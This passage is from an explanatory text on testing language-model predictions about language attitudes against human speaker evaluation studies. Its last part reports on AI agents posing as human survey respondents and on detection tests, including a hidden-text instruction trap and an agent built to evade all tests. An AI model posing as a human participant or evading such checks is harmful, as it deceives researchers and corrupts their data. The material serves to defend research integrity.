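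Calibration doesn't seem worth the effort for most speaker evaluation studies with online participants. It makes more sense when each participant is expensive, as in a study that sends fieldworkers to a village, but models are likely to predict worst in those communities.

### A protocol for a speaker evaluation study

A sociolinguist who uses a model only to choose what to test needs a human study that could prove the model wrong. One example is whether readers in the American South find people who write "workin" more polite than people who write "working", a possibility that Campbell-Kibler's small pilot with recordings tentatively suggested.

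Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should settle the model version, prompts, temperature, reasoning setting and number of runs, and save every prediction with its date. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of building a simulated sample and found that very few choices could dramatically change how well it matched human data. Someone who has already seen the human results could therefore choose settings that make the same model look good or bad. If the prompts need adjusting, the researcher can use pilot data for that and keep the main data for the test.

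The next step is to preregister the study by publishing a dated plan. The plan should include the hypothesis, the model's predictions, the analysis and the rules for excluding participants. Researchers should also state whether they will include model answers in the final estimate or used them only to choose what to test.

The plan also has to define disagreement, because otherwise almost any result could be called rough agreement. The researcher might decide to tolerate a gap of up to 4 points between the human and predicted effects. If the model predicts that "workin" raises politeness by 12 points, and people's ratings rise by 4 with a 95 per cent interval of 1 to 7, the gap is 8 points with an interval of 5 to 11. The two disagree because that whole interval is above 4. If people's ratings instead rise by 10, with an interval of 7 to 13, the gap is 2 points with an interval of −1 to 5.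 That interval extends past 4, so the result is inconclusive. The researcher can claim agreement only if the whole interval for the gap lies within 4 points of zero.

People and models should get the same texts and questions in the same layout, as in Nguyen and Rosseel's experiment. Order also matters, because someone who rates forty messages in a row compares each with the earlier ones, which a model can't do if every message comes in a separate prompt. The researcher can give the model the same sequence, or analyse participants' first ratings separately.

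Participants should come from the community that the claim is about. Here they should be people who grew up in the South, with a comparison group from elsewhere if the claim is that Southerners differ. A study with a general online sample would test a different claim, and the model is also most likely to have learned the views of people in that kind of sample.

The items should include a random sample of those that the model rejected, because otherwise the study can't show what the model misses. In the screening example, the 52 meanings that the researcher set aside included four real ones. Testing ten of the 52 gives a 59 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and testing twenty gives an 87 per cent chance.

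If the model's task differs from the human one in any way, a small group of people should also do the model's version, for example by typing numbers instead of moving a slider. This can show whether a disagreement between the model and the human participants comes from the task. When forty people took the Word Association Test, many seemed to sort the words by a rule, which changed what the test could be said to measure.

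The analysis should treat both participants and texts as random samples. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that researchers usually want to generalise beyond the particular words they used, just as they want to generalise beyond the particular people. If every participant rates every pair of texts, the variance of the average difference score is

*σ*ₚ²/*P* + *σ*ₜ²/*T* + *σ*ₑ²/(*PT*),

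where *P* is the number of participants, *T* is the number of pairs, and the three variances come from differences between participants, differences between pairs, and everything else. With standard deviations of 12, 10 and 20 points, 200 people who each rate 10 pairs give a standard error of 3.3 points. Fifty people who each rate 40 pairs also provide 2,000 ratings, but the standard error is 2.4. Recruiting more people can't make up for having few texts.

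Planning how much human data to collect matters because studies with too little data are more likely to overestimate an effect or get its direction wrong. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) reports some evidence that many linguistic studies using mixed-effects models have far too little data. If a small human study disagrees with a language model, the error could therefore be in the human study.

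### When the participants use AI

These designs all assume that the human answers come from humans. If some participants have a model answer for them, the researcher is partly comparing one model with another, and calibration becomes less accurate. In the friendliness example, if 20 per cent of the raters were AI agents that answered as the model did, the apparent human average would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 55, or 43, and the corrected estimate would rise from 42 to 45. The correlation between the supposedly human answers and the model's answers would probably rise as well, making the model look more useful than it is.

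In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported building an autonomous "synthetic respondent". The abstract, as reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person. Westwood's work showed that such agents were possible, but not how many were already taking surveys.

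Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best evidence on how common AI agents are in online surveys. They tried twelve detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on a range of AI agents. Seven tests were unusable because agents passed them or too many people failed them. The other five together caught every commercial agent that had simple instructions, and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the people. The team then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

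| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard, which uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

The rate for Prolific did not differ significantly from the in-person rate. Each platform had only 76 to 205 participants, so the ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew all of them, but that agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

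Participants also rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The Mechanical Turk sample found it much more acceptable than the people tested in person did (2.33 against 0.86), but the difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged answers.

Some survey researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood treats three things as one: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when given a link, and agents that maintain a panel account without human involvement. The last is much harder, since good panels track identities and devices over time. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that concluded this was not yet happening. Both the reply and the study have at least one author who works for Prolific,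 which has an interest in the answer, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific supports the same conclusion.

Human fraud may be a bigger problem for sociolinguists than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English and want the payment. A test for AI won't necessarily catch them, and their reaction to "workin" isn't evidence of how Southerners hear it.

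Participants' use of chatbots is a particular risk with open-ended questions, such as those asking for the first words that come to mind. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45 per cent of participants in one pilot on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Many of the answers seemed to be written by a model, though copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that model-written answers are more uniform and more positive than people's, especially about social groups. In a study of language attitudes, such answers could hide both stigma and disagreement. They would also undermine the open-ended check on a model's list of hypotheses, because readers who used a chatbot might well return the same list.

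Sociolinguists often recruit speakers of a small variety through a public link, which is riskier than using a good panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports a survey promoted through professional and social media networks. The survey collected 32 responses in three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and most of the responses looked AI-generated. Sending personal links through people known in the community would be safer.

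Zhang and colleagues' most effective test records how people type, including speed, rhythm and pasting. Another test hides an instruction in transparent text that only a machine is likely to read, though a blind participant's screen reader might read it aloud. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several tests and varying them, so that nobody can design an agent to evade them. For timed tasks such as the Implicit Association Test, odd response times are weak evidence of bots by themselves, since *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* argues that they don't imply them.

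Having participants talk may be the most useful safeguard in studies of speech communities. Rilla and colleagues suggest spoken answers or supervised video sessions, which are harder to automate but raise privacy concerns and take staff time. A minute of conversation would also let a speaker of the variety judge whether the participant really uses it. Researchers could hold these conversations with a random tenth of the sample and compare that group's ratings with those of the other participants.
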